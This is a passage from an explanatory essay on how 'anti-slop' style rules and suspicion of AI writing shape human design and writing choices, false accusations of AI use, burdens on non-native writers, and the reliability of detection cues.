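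Anti-slop rules are written for models, but some people have begun to apply them to themselves. According to Simson, the designer Naz Hamid redesigned a personal website and wrote about avoiding terracotta and serifs so that nobody would wonder whether the design was "created, not generated". Ethan Marcotte, another web designer, cited Chayka's article on the Claude look when describing a redesign. Simson reports making more deliberate design and writing choices for the same reason.

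This can lead to better work. In a passage quoted by Pixel Envy, Hamid describes looking for what felt personal and finding it in blueprints, indigo dyes and denim. Anthropic's current skill similarly advises starting from the subject's own material. But the choice also shows that protection from looking AI-made is temporary. People associated indigo with AI before they associated cream with it, although the blue of old denim differs noticeably from the purple-blue of a Tailwind button.

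The loss is greater for someone who liked cream and serifs before Claude used them and now gives them up. The blogger at Pixel Envy, whose own site already had similar colours, finds it interesting that people try to remove "any whiff of A.I." from their work even when they put it there themselves. If many designers give up styles they already liked, a model's habits narrow the choices of people who don't use the model.

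### Writers and the em dash

Writers face the same choice with the em dash, though it is hard to know how many have given it up. How strongly the mark suggests AI writing depends heavily on the kind of text. *SlopBench* found none in its collections of old emails and tweets, and only 0.026 per 1,000 words in blog posts, while the models it tested averaged between 1.5 and 16.5. But Freeburg found an average of 3.23 in published essays, which is within the models' range.

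An em dash is therefore unusual in a short email but ordinary in an essay. Some of the difference comes from the age of the collections and the keyboards used, since many people type a hyphen instead. An essayist who drops em dashes to avoid being suspected of using AI gives up a normal part of the genre, and that suspicion is already out of date for some models, including ChatGPT.

### False accusations

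Changing one's style may not prevent an accusation of using AI. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (Miklian and Katsos, 2026) examines 25 million comments on Hacker News and Reddit from 2023 to 2026. The share of these accusations that included an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites, and "slop" came to account for 94% of the insults. When the researchers compared comments that had drawn an accusation with similar ones that hadn't, the features that distinguish AI text from human text did not predict which human comments people accused.

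Miklian and Katsos conclude that the accusations often serve to police who belongs in a discussion. If so, a commenter who stops using em dashes will gain little, because the dashes weren't the real reason for the attack. But vocabulary did matter to the experts Russell and colleagues tested, who sometimes mistook a human article for AI because of a word like "crucial".

People also disagree about what to look for. In *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026), more than 90% of respondents felt they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written a text. Some said they recognised it by flowery words and long, detailed sentences, and others by plain words and short sentences. Some saw errors as a sign of AI and others saw their absence as one, so no writer could satisfy all of these readers.

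Being mistaken for AI can have serious consequences in professional settings. In *I've been mistaken for a chatbot* (2024), a scientist describes submitting a paper that had gone through the usual outlines, drafts and revisions, without any text from ChatGPT. A reviewer called it "obviously Chat GPT" and the editor found the style unusual, but neither offered evidence. Saved drafts could help authors defend themselves, but keeping them for that reason puts the burden of proof on the author.

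That burden is probably heavier for people writing in a second language. Earlier research found that detection software more often misclassified non-native writers' English as AI-made. Many of them learned formal English from set phrases and fixed essay structures, which readers may now mistake for AI writing. They also have good reasons to let a model correct their grammar. A Korean biologist who does so may end up with a paper full of "crucial" and "underscores" without knowing that these words make an English-speaking reviewer suspicious. A rule file could remove them, but someone has to judge whether the replacements sound natural, which is what the author wanted help with.

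### AI text that is harder to recognise

Anti-slop rules can spare readers some clichés, but they can also hide the use of AI. Readers often treat the absence of known signs as evidence of a human author. In an example from *Show, Don't TELL* (2026), one person judged a text to be human partly because it had "none of the usual AI-repeated words". The rules remove such signs whether or not the user means to deceive anyone. Wikipedia's volunteers warn that this can also hide deeper faults. An obvious phrase might lead an editor to discover an invented source, so an article that keeps the source but loses the phrase is more likely to survive.

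Judging texts by the remaining signs then becomes less fair to people who use them naturally. In the earlier example, a phrase appeared in 20% of AI texts and 2% of human ones, so a text containing it had a 53% chance of being AI-made. If anti-slop rules cut the 20% to 5%, then among 1,000 texts, 100 of them by AI, the phrase will appear in 5 by AI and 18 by people. The chance falls to 22%, so anyone who still treats the phrase as proof of AI will be wrong more than three times out of four.

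Telling readers when AI helped write something would reduce the need to guess, and a text can be both honestly labeled and well written. But where disclosure lowers ratings or trust, writers have a reason to leave the label off. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found a related problem with unlabeled pictures. People tended to credit the ones they liked to human artists, regardless of who or what had made them.
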